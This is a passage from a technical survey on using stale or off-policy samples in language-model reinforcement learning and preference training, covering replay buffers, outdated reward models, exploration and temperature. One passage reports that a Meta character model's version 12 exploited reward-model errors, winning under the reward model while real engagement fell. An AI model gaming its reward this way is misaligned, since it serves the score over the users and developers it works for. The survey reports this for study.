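| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
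| GRPO | 21.6% | 28.0% | 36.1% |
| GAC | 21.5% | 28.8% | 35.6% |
| VCPO | 38.8% | 33.6% | 43.6% |
| TIC-GRPO | 37.8% | 51.8% | 58.0% |
| GMC-GRPO | 41.5% | 56.2% | 59.6% |

GAC gave no clear benefit over GRPO, but the delay was more than four times the longest in its own experiments. VCPO's result is harder to reconcile with its stability at delays of up to 128 steps. That was an upper limit, so many samples could be younger, whereas the average delay here was above 128 steps. The models and the pattern of delays also differed. The researchers' own method comes out ahead in each of these comparisons, which is a reason to give more weight to tests by other groups.

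Even for plain GRPO, the longest tolerable delay differs between studies. In *GAC*, GRPO training of Qwen3-1.7B collapsed around step 220 with a fixed lag of 8 and around step 130 with a lag of 32. Zhang and Zhang trained the base version of the same model for 8,000 steps and saw almost no loss of accuracy at refresh intervals of up to 64. Their batches included only prompts with both correct and incorrect answers, and their samples varied in age, down to zero. Whether training stays stable depends as much on the learning rate as on the refresh interval, so a maximum safe delay is of little use unless the learning rate is also given.

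The studies also differ on whether developers can predict a collapse. *GAC* reports that gradients began to align about 40 to 70 steps before the reward fell. Song and colleagues found that, close to the stability boundary, gradient similarity could stay as low as in a stable run and rise only around the time of the collapse. Low similarity is therefore weak evidence that a run is safe.

### From checkable answers to learned reward models

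All these results come from mathematics and arithmetic puzzles with checkable answers. The algebra of importance weights should apply unchanged to preference training, because the weights don't depend on the reward. Weights will still become more uneven as outputs get longer, and old batches will still contain only outputs that the old policy wrote. Chat answers are often shorter than mathematical reasoning, which should make their weights less uneven. The trade-off between refresh interval and learning rate is a reasonable starting point, though a developer would have to measure the boundary again.

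Collapse may be harder to detect with a learned reward model. These studies identified collapse from a checker's scores, which are low when the model stops solving problems. A learned reward model's scores can keep rising while the answers get worse, as they did in best-of-N selection on GSM8K with a weak reward model.

The findings on KL penalties may not transfer either. Huang and colleagues trained without a penalty towards the reference policy. When they added a small one to a GSM8K run with capped weights, it lowered peak accuracy and did not prevent collapse. But a reliable checker makes few of the scoring errors that the penalty is meant to guard against, so the penalty may be more useful with a learned reward model.

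GGPO's settings would need particular care. With $\beta=0.01$, a difference of 0.05 between two scores changes the target probability ratio by a factor of about 150. Scoring answers 0 if wrong and 1 if right never produces differences this small, but a reward model often does, and many of them are noise. Replacing the reference policy each round strengthens the effect, as it did for REBEL. After 50 rounds solved exactly, the effective $\beta$ would be 0.0002.

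Online DPO tolerated long refresh intervals in summarisation runs that used a learned reward model, but those runs lasted only 256 steps. The Llama models trained on mathematics at a learning rate of $10^{-7}$ didn't collapse until step 320, so short preference runs can't rule out a later failure.

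## Keeping samples and labels from earlier rounds

Samples can become old because of long delays in a system, but developers also keep old samples on purpose. An early example is Llama 2, the chat model that Meta released in 2023 after several rounds of preference training. For some rounds, Meta trained the model only on the best outputs of the latest round, and some of its abilities got worse. Meta then added top outputs from all earlier rounds to the training data.

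Poor coverage can cause such a loss. Suppose an early version of a model rhymes in 20% of its poems, and a later version in only 0.5%. Four samples from the early version include at least one rhyming poem 59% of the time, compared with 2% for the later version. Best-of-4 training on the later samples therefore includes almost no rhyming poems, however highly the reward model scores rhymes. A single stored rhyming poem from the early version can provide the missing example.

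On prompts where the model has improved, imitating stored outputs pulls it back towards worse ones.

### Two ways to add old winners

The size of this pull depends on how old winners enter the training set. In an ideal case of two rounds of best-of-4 training, the model matches the first round's winners exactly. Each first-round winner has a 3.9% chance of being in the initial policy's top 1%, and each second-round winner has a 14.9% chance.

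If the developer trains on both sets with equal weight, the average chance that a winner is in the top 1% is 9.4%, well below what the new winners alone would give. The developer could instead train only on the best of all eight outputs for each prompt. That output's reward follows $F^4\times F^{16}=F^{20}$, and its chance of being in the top 1% rises to 18.2%. The best output is an old one on about a fifth of the prompts. This would happen much more often on prompts for rhyming poems, where the model has got worse.

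Competition requires rescoring every earlier output with the current reward model, because scores from different reward models are not on a common scale. An output that the reward model greatly overrates can also keep winning round after round, since new outputs must beat its inflated score. An age limit would eventually remove it.

### What a replay buffer holds

A replay buffer stores earlier outputs and supplies part of each training batch. Each entry usually holds the prompt, the output, its reward or advantage, the step at which the model generated it, and the probability the model gave each token at that step, which is needed to compute importance ratios. The developer chooses which outputs to store, how long to keep them, how often to train on each one, and how many new outputs to include with them.

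Four papers make these decisions differently. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) replays outputs with large advantages to get more out of rare results. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) favours large rewards but reduces an output's priority as it ages. *DyJR* (2026) uses old successes only to stop the policy from abandoning them. *ReFlow* (Tian, Su and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce the time spent on generation. All four papers tested their methods on tasks with automatic scoring, such as mathematics, code and simple games, and not on learned human preferences.

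| Work | Outputs stored | Age limit | Priority | Old outputs used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoo and colleagues | Those for prompts with mixed results | 10 training steps | Large advantage | One for every two new ones |
| Ma and colleagues | All | None, but priority decays | Large reward, positive or negative | Two extra batches per round |
| *DyJR* | Some of the correct ones | 8 training steps | None | One for every eight new ones |
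| Tian and colleagues | All | One policy version | None | At most half the batch |

The age limits in the table are not directly comparable. One training step in *DyJR* is a round of 36 gradient steps, so an output at the limit of eight training steps is at least 288 gradient steps old.

### Replaying rare results

In GRPO, an output's advantage is large in absolute value if its result is unusual for its prompt. When one of eight solutions is correct, its advantage is about 2.6 and each failure's is about −0.4. Yoo and colleagues sample stored outputs with probability proportional to the square root of the advantage's absolute value. The lone success therefore gets 27% of the draws from its group, compared with 12.5% under uniform sampling. A lone failure among seven successes gets the same priority.

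The stored advantage keeps its original value, so it can become outdated. If the model later solves the same problem half the time, a new correct solution has an advantage of 1, but the stored solution still has an advantage of 2.6. The ten-step limit restricts this error but does not remove it.

Over three runs per setting, replay raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 15.9% to 16.5% for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and from 27.8% to 29.4% for the 4-billion-parameter version. The larger gain is less certain because the standard deviation between replay runs was 2.3 points for that model. A single run with an 8-billion-parameter model showed no gain.

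Yoo and colleagues then varied the age limit and the priority rule for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, running each setting once. The last column gives the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 8 or 16 attempts.

| Setting | Average accuracy | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 15.8% | 27.6% |
| Age limit 1 | 16.5% | 29.6% |
| Age limit 10 | 16.6% | 32.4% |
| Age limit 60 | 15.3% | 26.7% |
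| Age limit 10, random choice | 16.2% | 29.0% |

Replay with a limit of 60 did worse than no replay at all. The differences between the other replay settings are small and may be partly due to chance, especially in the last column.

Keeping all the new outputs in the batch mattered more. When the optimiser drew the whole batch from a common pool of new and old outputs, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 23.5%, compared with 26.7% without replay. Old outputs can therefore reduce accuracy by displacing new ones, even when they are at most ten steps old.

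Replay also makes each step longer, since the optimiser trains on more tokens. Part of the advantage remained after allowing for this extra training. At equal numbers of trained tokens, the 4-billion-parameter model with replay led the one without it by 0.75 points on four contests, after seeing 86% as many prompts.

### Letting priority fade with age

Ma and colleagues replace the sharp age limit with a gradual decline. An output with reward $r$ and age $\Delta$ has priority

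$$p=(|r|+\epsilon)\,e^{-\Delta/\tau}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and the optimiser chooses outputs in proportion to $p^{0.6}$. If failures score 0, this rule replays almost nothing but successes, whereas the advantage rule also replays surprising failures.

The exponential form comes from the effective sample size. For $n$ outputs from an old policy $\mu$, Ma and colleagues show that

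$$\text{ESS}\;\leq\; n\,e^{-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\mu)}$$

They then assume that the divergence grows in proportion to age, which is only a heuristic. In the earlier example, where the probability of the better of two messages went from 0.1 to 0.3, the divergence was 0.15. The effective sample size is therefore at most 86% by the bound, and its actual value is 69%.

Their experiments included multi-step tasks, where collecting samples is slow. On a question-answering task with a search engine, a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 50.8% of the time without replay, 33.6% with replay whose priorities never faded, and 74.2% with replay whose priorities faded. On a box-pushing puzzle scored from −1 to 3, a much smaller model scored 0.49 without replay, −0.91 with non-fading priorities, and 2.30 with fading priorities. Both kinds of replay used two extra updates per round, so extra training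 can't explain the difference between them.

The effect is surprisingly large for such a gentle decay. With the default $\tau=500$, an output's priority takes about 350 steps to halve, and even then the optimiser samples it two-thirds as often as a new output with the same reward. Yet in the puzzle, slowing the decay to $\tau=1500$ brought the score back down to −0.90. The results are the peak of each run, without margins of error, and they are inconsistent for one navigation task. The main comparison gives a success rate of 30.5% with fading priorities, but the test of $\tau=500$ gives 26.6%, which is below the 29.7% without replay. Like Yoo and colleagues' work, the experiments suggest that replay needs some control on age, but they are weak evidence for how much that control improves results.

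### Old successes as a restraint

*DyJR* doesn't train the policy to earn the old reward again. It adds a penalty for moving away from recent correct solutions. For each token in a stored solution, let $u$ be the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The penalty is

$$f(u)=u\log u-(u+1)\log\frac{u+1}{2}$$

It is zero at $u=1$ and positive elsewhere. Its derivative shows how this use of the token differs from others. The table shows which way and how strongly the token's log-probability is pushed, before multiplying by any coefficient. The middle column assumes an advantage of 1 and no clipping.

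| Current probability relative to stored | Imitation | Policy gradient with importance ratio | Penalty in *DyJR* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +1 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| 0.3 | +1 | +0.30 | +0.23 |
| 1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | +1 | +2 | −0.58 |

Imitation always pushes the model towards the old solution, even if the model now writes it more often than before. The penalty pulls the token back towards its stored probability, whether the current probability is higher or lower. The upward pull is strongest when the token has lost about 70% of its stored probability, and it is close to zero once the token is very rare. The penalty can therefore preserve an alternative that is becoming less likely, but can do little to restore an ability the model has lost.

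This suits a buffer that fills early and empties quickly. During the first 20 rounds, *DyJR* stores correct solutions equal to at most 20% of each round's outputs, and later at most 5%. Using the 5% limit from the start lowered average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 34.1% to 31.3%, while keeping the 20% limit throughout changed it by only 0.1 points.

With a Qwen3 base model of 4 billion parameters, the full method reached 34.1% over three runs, against 29.8% for GRPO. Single runs with the same buffer separate the effect of which samples are kept from the effect of how they are used. Replaying the solutions through an importance-weighted policy gradient instead of the penalty gave 32.6%, so about two-thirds of the improvement over GRPO did not need the penalty. When the buffer accepted solutions only from prompts that the model always solved, the policy gradient gave 30.1% and the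 penalty 30.4%.

The best age limit depends on which solutions the buffer accepts. With the normal acceptance rule, accuracy fell from 34.1% to 32.9%, 31.7% and 30.9% as the limit rose from 8 rounds to 16, 32 and 64. With the stricter rule, raising the limit from 8 to 32 increased accuracy from 30.4% to 31.3%, probably because the buffer held too few solutions at the lower limit. The full method also kept using more kinds of solutions than GRPO did.

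### Replaying samples to save generation

Tian and colleagues use replay to keep the training processors busy. When too few new outputs are ready, the trainer fills up to half the batch with outputs it has already used. Each replayed output gets half the weight of a new one, so replay contributes at most a third of the gradient if all outputs are equally long.

They support this with an analysis of gradient error. Under simplifying assumptions, a suitably weighted set of replayed outputs reduces the error compared with training on the available new outputs alone. A comparison with a full batch of new outputs is less favourable. If the full batch has a gradient variance of $v$, half of it has a variance of $2v$. Adding an equally noisy half-batch of old outputs, with a third of the weight, gives

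$$\Big(\frac49+\frac19\Big)\times 2v\approx 1.1\,v$$

plus any bias from their age. Replay thus recovers most of the precision lost by generating half as many outputs, but it is no better than generating them all. The benefit has to come from the time saved.

In mathematics runs on models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, the system's throughput was 1.19 to 2.06 times that of competing systems. With the 8-billion-parameter model, its training processors were idle 15.5% of the time, compared with 55.8% for an asynchronous system. But throughput here counts every token the trainer processes, including replayed ones, so using each output twice would raise it even if the model learned nothing from the second use.

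Training reward over time is better evidence. The 8-billion-parameter model reached similar rewards substantially sooner than the other systems did, and its final reward was comparable. But besides using replay, the system moves processors between generation and training and schedules requests adaptively. No experiment removes replay alone, so its share of the time saved is unknown. In a separate test with a 4-billion-parameter model, reusing a fixed share of the previous step's outputs without these controls slowed learning and gave a worse final result.

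### Old labels on new samples

A checker's result stays valid in later rounds because a correct solution stays correct, but a reward model trained on old human comparisons can give outdated scores even to fresh samples.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a Meta model that plays AI characters in conversations on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. As annotators compared new responses, the team retrained its reward models on all the comparisons so far. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with the annotators on four batches from 2024. The first figure in each cell is for static data, where annotators judged responses in finished conversations. The second is for interactive data, where they chatted with the character themselves.

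| Reward model's latest data | 23 September | 18 October | 18 November | 29 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% / 60.8% | 57.2% / 50.3% | 55.8% / 50.0% | 57.5% / 51.3% |
| 18 October | 71.5% / 63.4% | 72.1% / 64.4% | 55.7% / 51.0% | 55.5% / 52.1% |
| 18 November | 73.2% / 64.5% | 74.3% / 62.4% | 72.5% / 62.8% | 61.9% / 54.6% |
| 29 December | 74.2% / 64.4% | 73.5% / 63.1% | 75.4% / 64.8% | 74.2% / 66.9% |

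On later batches, accuracy was roughly 55–60% for static data and 50–55% for interactive data, where guessing gives 50%. If the errors were random, a developer would need about ten times as many pairs labelled at 57% accuracy as at 72% to get an equally clear training signal. Systematic errors would be worse, because adding more pairs wouldn't cancel them out.

Changes in the policy may not be the main cause of the drop in accuracy. Gradual drift in the policy should have lowered the September model's accuracy further with each batch, but the model did about as well on the December batch as on the October one. The conversations, the questions put to annotators and the product also changed during the project. The scores on a model's own batches also exaggerate the drop if they include comparisons the model trained on.

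Adding new labels restored the accuracy, and keeping the old ones did no visible harm. The December model, trained on all four batches, did at least as well on the September data as the September model had. Nie and colleagues credit their stable annotation guidelines for this. They did not test a reward model trained only on the latest batch, so the table doesn't show how much the old comparisons contributed.

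Nie and colleagues concluded that version 12 of their policy had exploited errors in the reward model. The reward model preferred version 12's responses to its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users, but only 43.7% of the time on internal conversations. In a live test, engagement per active user then fell by 2.9%. The team now tries to keep win rates under the reward model below 65%.

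Prompts can also be old. In a multi-turn conversation, the prompt includes earlier turns that a previous version of the model may have written. Nie and colleagues trained two models from the same checkpoint by reinforcement learning, one with prompts from the latest model's conversations and one with prompts from older versions' conversations. Both models wrote new responses during training, but the one trained with recent prompts got 10.6% more engagement per active user. Some of this difference may be due to changes in the topics users raised, rather than to the older models' turns.

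### Correcting the reward model

A developer without new labels can reweight the old comparisons so that the reward model is most accurate on outputs the current policy still writes:

$$L=-\,w(y_w)\,w(y_l)\,\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $w$ is an output's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Reweighting changes the solution only if the reward model can't fit all the comparisons at once, since otherwise the same scores are optimal under every weighting.

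The product of two importance weights is even less stable than a single weight. If the policy has made every token 1% more probable in both of two 500-token outputs, the comparison's weight is about 21,000. Reweighting also can't replace missing human judgments about kinds of output that the old policy never wrote. It is therefore most useful after small changes in the policy.

After larger changes, the developer needs some comparisons of current outputs, at least to measure how accurate the reward model is on them. With 400 comparisons, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish an accuracy of 57% from one of 72%.

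### When the model has overtaken the preferred answers

Old comparisons can also mislead even when every label is correct. When companies move to a stronger translation model, the human corrections they have are often of an older system's output. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) call such data stale if, in a substantial share of examples, the corrected translation is better than the current model's in a few respects and worse in all others. Their definition is based on translation quality, not the number of gradient steps, and the old translations come from different systems.

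Imitation would teach the model both the strengths and the weaknesses of these corrections. DPO would widen the gap between the corrected translation $y_w$ and the original $y_l$, and might make the corrected one more probable even though the model now writes something better. StalePO instead uses

$$L=\sigma(\tilde r_w)-\sigma(\tilde r_w-\tilde r_l)+\lambda\max\Big(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_b\mid x)}\Big)$$

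where $y_b$ is a translation that the model wrote before training. Each $\tilde r$ is DPO's implicit reward plus a measure of how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved along that translation.

At the start both values of $\tilde r$ are 0, and the loss lowers the probability of only the original machine translation. Once that translation's value has fallen to $\tilde r_l=-2$, the loss lowers the probability of both translations, pushing slightly harder on the corrected one. The last term raises the probability of the model's own translation whenever it drops below its level before training. The model thus learns from the difference between the two old translations without imitating either.

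Dhaipule and colleagues trained a model with 120 billion parameters on about 24,000 corrected English-to-Hindi translations, selected for improvements in style and punctuation. A language-model judge checked each new translation on seven criteria. The table shows the change in the share of translations that met all seven.

| Training | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Imitation of the corrections | +1.8 |
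| DPO | −0.4 |
| Downward push only | +0.6 |
| Downward push and protection of the model's own translation | +7.4 |
| StalePO | +14.9 |

Professional translators confirmed the improvement on 2,000 segments, finding a rise of 13.8 points. Accuracy, one of the seven checks, fell by 5.4 points in the judge's ratings and 3.5 in the translators', mostly because the model left some words untranslated. The gain on English-to-Turkish was 4.6 points, with 10,000 unselected corrections and a stronger starting point. Each result comes from a single training run. The company did not disclose the absolute pass rates, so the size of the gains is hard to assess.

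Old corrections were also a poor standard for evaluation. Imitation raised BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the corrections, by 8.4 points, while StalePO lowered it by about one point. Choosing between the methods by BLEU would have favored imitation, which barely improved the pass rate.

StalePO suits only this situation. The model has nothing left to learn from corrections that it already beats in every respect. If the corrections are better throughout, Dhaipule and colleagues recommend training the model to imitate them instead.

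### One old winner, one old loser and one old comparison

In the example of the message to a noisy neighbour, suppose the model now usually asks politely, gives a reason and suggests a time to turn the music down. The current reward model gives these messages about 2.5. The developer still has the early-shift message (which scores 1.9), the threat to call the police, and a record that a reader preferred the plain polite request to "Turn it down."

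Imitating the early-shift message would pull the model back toward its earlier behavior. Keeping the message as a candidate does no harm on this prompt, because it would lose to the new messages. If the model stopped giving reasons, the early-shift message would win again and become worth imitating. A penalty like the one in *DyJR* could keep the message available in the meantime, provided that the model hasn't almost stopped writing it.

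The threat is a useful negative example only if the model still makes threats. If it has almost stopped, further DPO passes would mainly risk making good messages that share the threat's wording less likely.

The human comparison is still correct and belongs in the reward model's training data. Using it as a DPO pair is riskier, because this could make the plain request more common and better messages less common. The comparison also doesn't show whether readers like being told when to turn the music down. To learn that, the developer needs to have readers compare two of the model's current messages.

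## Exploration and the choice of sampling method

Asking readers to compare two of the model's current messages is useful only if the messages differ. Suppose 97% of its messages now make a polite request, give a reason and suggest a time. Two new samples will then both follow this pattern 94% of the time, and readers can choose only between wordings. More samples from the same policy would mostly follow the pattern too, so to find something better the developer needs exploration, which means sampling outputs that the policy rarely produces.

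### Entropy and pass@k

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability:

$$H(\pi)=-\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

Entropy is zero when the policy always writes the same output. In the example with two messages, it is 0.33 when the better message has probability 0.1, 0.69 at probability 0.53 and 0.06 at 0.99. Training can therefore raise entropy before lowering it, and a fall partly reflects that the model has learned which message is better. Nobody can sum over every possible text, so researchers usually average the entropy of the next token over sampled outputs. This average also counts trivial choices of wording.

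For tasks with checkable answers, pass@k is more direct. It is the chance that at least one of $k$ outputs is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

and researchers average this over problems. Training can raise pass@1, the average success rate, while lowering pass@k, as in this example with two problems.

| | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@4 | pass@16 |
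|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.10 | 30% | 47% | 64% | 91% |
| After training | 0.80 | 0.01 | 40.5% | 49% | 52% | 57% |

The trained model is better for a user who wants one answer. But a next round of best-of-16 training would find a correct solution to problem B only 15% of the time, compared with 81% before training. Some methods need both a correct and an incorrect solution to contrast. Eight samples include both for 78% of problems before training and 45% after it. Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip roughly half of the mathematics prompts in each batch because the samples were all correct or all incorrect.

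### Variety over rounds of training

Lanchantin and colleagues also tracked next-token entropy. In mathematics, it fell substantially under semi-online DPO, online DPO and GRPO, although average solution length stayed stable. It fell less in chat, perhaps because a reward model gives graded scores while a checker gives only right or wrong. Offline DPO showed no such fall, but that result isn't comparable with the others because the researchers measured entropy on the training outputs. In the offline run, those outputs came from the starting model, so the measurement could miss a loss of variety in the trained model's own outputs. The researchers tried adding an entropy bonus to the DPO loss at several strengths, and found it hard to keep entropy stable.

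*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) provides the most direct evidence on pass@k. Over successive epochs of self-improvement, pass@k rose for small $k$ and fell slightly for large $k$. The table above shows the same pattern in a much stronger form.

Average success can collapse too. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with REINFORCE on programming problems, with rewards from a checker. In one run, pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps but fell to near zero by step 200. Lin then ran chains of ten consecutive 20-step training periods with several random seeds. Accuracy at the end of the chain averaged 20.7% with GRPO and 11.8% with REINFORCE, but with both methods it ended a typical period about 17 points below its peak. KL-style penalties did not prevent the collapse.

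Lin attributes the collapse to the policy narrowing around brittle patterns. The updates must also have moved probability onto wrong programs, because a policy that had narrowed onto correct ones would have kept a high pass@1.

Training problems, like answers, can lose variety. *R-Diverse* (2026) studied self-play, in which models generate their own training problems. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the average mathematics score of an existing method, R-Zero, fell from 49.1 after the third round to 42.9 after the fifth. A version that penalised recycled problems and repeated skills kept improving and reached 52.6. Problem difficulty also matters. In *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026), pass@1 declined over the rounds when tasks were too easy and became unstable when they were too hard. Gains often slowed after the second round.

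In 2024, Lin, Wu and colleagues' *Progress or Regress?* found that repeated imitation and DPO raised pass@1 but reduced output variety and accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of problem. *B-STaR*, from the same year, adjusted the sampling temperature and reward threshold between rounds to balance exploration against the use of what the model already did well.

### Temperature

Temperature is the simplest control on variety. With temperature $\tau$, the sampler draws each token from

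$$\pi_\tau(\text{token})\;\propto\;\pi(\text{token})^{1/\tau}$$

If one token has probability 0.1 and its only alternative has 0.9, the rarer token's probability becomes 0.025 at temperature $\tau=0.6$ and 0.19 at $\tau=1.5$. A higher temperature improves the coverage of unlikely outputs, but it also makes unlikely mistakes more common, and these add up over a long text. If the chance that a token ruins the output rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, the share of 500-token outputs without such a token falls from 61% to 8%. At any temperature other than 1, even a fresh sample comes from a slightly different distribution than the policy in training.

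The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that a 32-billion-parameter model learned faster at a sampling temperature of 1.0 than at 0.6 during reinforcement learning on mathematics. A low temperature can make all the sampled solutions to a problem alike, or all correct, which leaves GRPO little to compare.

For DPO, the results suggest that moderate sampling temperatures work best. *InCo-DPO* (2025) found that temperature barely changed the average reward, but samples at low temperatures were too similar for the model to learn much, and samples at high temperatures diverged from the current policy. In *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025), which ran three rounds of DPO with Gemma 2 2B, lowering the temperature to about 0.9 helped because it produced rejected answers closer in quality to the preferred ones. Below that, preferred and rejected answers became hard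 to tell apart. The threshold differed between models. It probably also rises during training as entropy falls, so a temperature that suits the first round may be too low for the fifth.

Raising the sampling temperature varies both content and wording, but usually only the content needs more variety. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) samples a statement of intent first and then the response, using a higher temperature for the intent. In DPO training, this gave higher reward at the same level of variety than using one temperature for both steps, by over 25% at some levels.

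The benefit of variety depends on how many samples are drawn. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), some higher-temperature runs were less accurate than standard DPO with a single sample but more accurate in best-of-$N$ selection at large $N$. At the highest temperatures, quality fell so far that drawing more samples never made up for the loss.

### Choosing which samples to train on

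When the model writes several candidates per prompt, the developer has to choose a pair for DPO. The table shows what three rules select from four candidates if scores follow a normal distribution. Scores are in standard deviations from the policy's average.

| Pair | Preferred output | Rejected output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random candidates | +0.56 | −0.56 | 1.13 |
| The best and a random other | +1.03 | −0.34 | 1.37 |
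| The best and the worst | +1.03 | −1.03 | 2.06 |

Choosing the worst candidate as the rejected output, instead of a random one, widens the gap between the preferred and rejected outputs by half but leaves the preferred output unchanged. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) cite experiments by Khaki and colleagues in which the two rules performed similarly on several tasks. In mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues paired one random correct solution with one random incorrect one. Training on every such combination made no substantial difference.

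These rules only decide which of the policy's samples stay in the training data, so they can't add outputs that the policy didn't generate. Pairing the best response with the worst also leaves out everything in between. To avoid redundant choices, *AMPO* (2025) selects responses with extreme rewards that also lie far apart in an embedding space, where similar texts are close together. It reports more varied selections than standard rules produce, which is weaker evidence than more varied outputs from the trained model would be.

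More elaborate selection may not be worth the extra time. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that first picks the prompts with the highest entropy and then the pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implicit reward. Each cycle took about 20 times as long as with random pairs, and win rates were no better overall. The researchers suggest that samples from the current policy are already informative enough for random choice to work well.

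Active selection did help in one unstable case. When Gemma 2B was trained to be harmless, random selection lowered its average score on general benchmarks by 9.6 points under one judge and 12.4 under another, while active selection left it almost unchanged. The standard deviations for random selection were 15.9 and 14.1, so a few collapsed runs account for most of the loss. A high win rate did not rule out collapse, since some models in these tests won over 90% of comparisons under a weak judge while losing more than 10 points on the benchmarks.

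### Mixed samplers and exploration bonuses

Another way to widen coverage is to mix samples from the current policy with samples from another, such as the reference policy. If half come from each, every output has at least half the probability that either policy gives it. The mixture can recover outputs that training has made rare, much as a replay buffer can, but it is unlikely to find outputs that both policies almost never produce. It also takes half the samples from a policy that is usually worse.

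In *InCo-DPO*, a stronger model writes the first few tokens of an output, four by default, and the policy being trained writes the rest. The average reward rose with the length of this opening up to about 50 tokens. A short opening can thus lead the policy to answers it would rarely start on its own, while most of the text still comes from the policy.

Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), from Xie and colleagues, pairs an output from the current policy with one from the reference policy and adds a bonus to the DPO loss:

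$$L=L_{\text{DPO}}+\alpha\sum_{\tilde y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)$$

Minimising the second term makes the reference policy's typical outputs less probable and others more probable. Suppose the reference policy writes A and B 49.5% of the time each and C 1% of the time, and readers have found A and B equally good but have never seen C. The DPO loss doesn't determine C's probability. The average of $\log\pi_\theta$ in the bonus is −0.74 at the start, −0.78 if C's odds fall by a factor of 100, and −1.38 if they rise by a factor of 100. If C's odds can't change by more than this in either direction, the total loss is lowest when the policy writes C about half the time. The next round compares C with the other outputs, and if readers dislike it, the DPO term lowers its probability again.

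The theory assumes that training finds the global minimum of the loss. An ordinary optimiser might not, because the bonus has an average gradient of zero when the policy equals the reference policy. A language model also has a vast number of untested outputs, most of them nonsense, so the bonus depends on features that generalise from tested outputs to good untested ones. Kim and colleagues describe the objectives of exploration methods in general as complex and often impractical.

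Their alternative changes the sampler and keeps the ordinary DPO loss. Half the samples come from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution that the developer computes before training. For each prompt, this distribution minimizes the largest uncertainty about any response's relative reward, which statisticians call a G-optimal design. A second calculation sets how often to use each prompt.

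In the earlier example where the only feature is whether a message gives a reason, the design would include a reason in half the messages. Mixing in the design keeps the feature-level coverage at 2 or less, however rarely the current policy gives a reason. In theory, two rounds are then enough, with a number of pairs per round on the order of

$$\frac{d\,R^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $R$ bounds the distance to the target and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. The initial coverage does not appear. However, Kim and colleagues ran no experiment with this sampler, and it would be hard to use. The developer would need a separate calculation for every prompt, and a supply of real responses with the required features. The design also ignores quality, so readers might spend much of their time comparing poor outputs.

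### When a model's own answers teach it less

So far, the alternatives to plain on-policy sampling have aimed to add variety to fresh data. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) question whether training should start with the model's own answers. They used DPO to train models on either the models' own answers or the stored answers in UltraFeedback. The same preference model, PairRM, labelled both sets. The gains below are in percentage points of length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

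| Model | Win rate before | Test score | Gain from stored answers | Gain from own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6% | 0.62 | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1% | 0.40 | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Zephyr after a round on stored answers | 20.8% | 0.66 | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Zephyr after a round on its own answers | 13.7% | 0.58 | +8.5 | +5.5 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8% | 0.23 | +0.2 | −1.6 |
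| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | 0.35 | +1.8 | −0.6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1.8% | 0.22 | −0.5 | −0.8 |

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing training into two stages. In the first, preference injection, the model doesn't yet produce good answers often enough to learn from them, and it benefits most from varied data. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it already produces good answers often enough and benefits most from high-quality data. On this account, Llama 3 was in the second stage from the start, Zephyr entered it after a round of training on stored answers, and the three weakest models never reached it.

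To determine a model's stage, Sun and colleagues take two of its own answers and two stored answers to each prompt. The preference model compares each of the model's own answers with each stored answer, making four comparisons per prompt. The test score in the table is the share of comparisons that the model's own answers win, and a score below 0.5 puts the model in the first stage. (The formula printed in the paper swaps the two counts, but only this reading fits the paper's algorithm and results.) A model's stage therefore depends on the dataset and the judge. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that Llama 3 could also be in the first stage if the stored answers were better.

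After Zephyr had trained for a round on its own answers, the test score of 0.58 favoured another such round, but training on stored answers helped more. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the low quality of Zephyr's answers, which won only 46% of comparisons with the stored ones after a correction for length. The judge's bias toward longer answers may explain why Zephyr's answers still won most of the comparisons in the test.

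The pattern was broadly similar with another contrastive loss, SLiC-HF. But when Llama 3 trained for one round on stored answers and then for another on its own answers, the second round cut its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%, although the score was 0.66.

The best evidence for two stages comes from Zephyr, because the data source that worked better for it changed after one round. The three weakest models provide less evidence because their win rates are so low that differences of a point or two could be noise.

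### Which properties of the data matter

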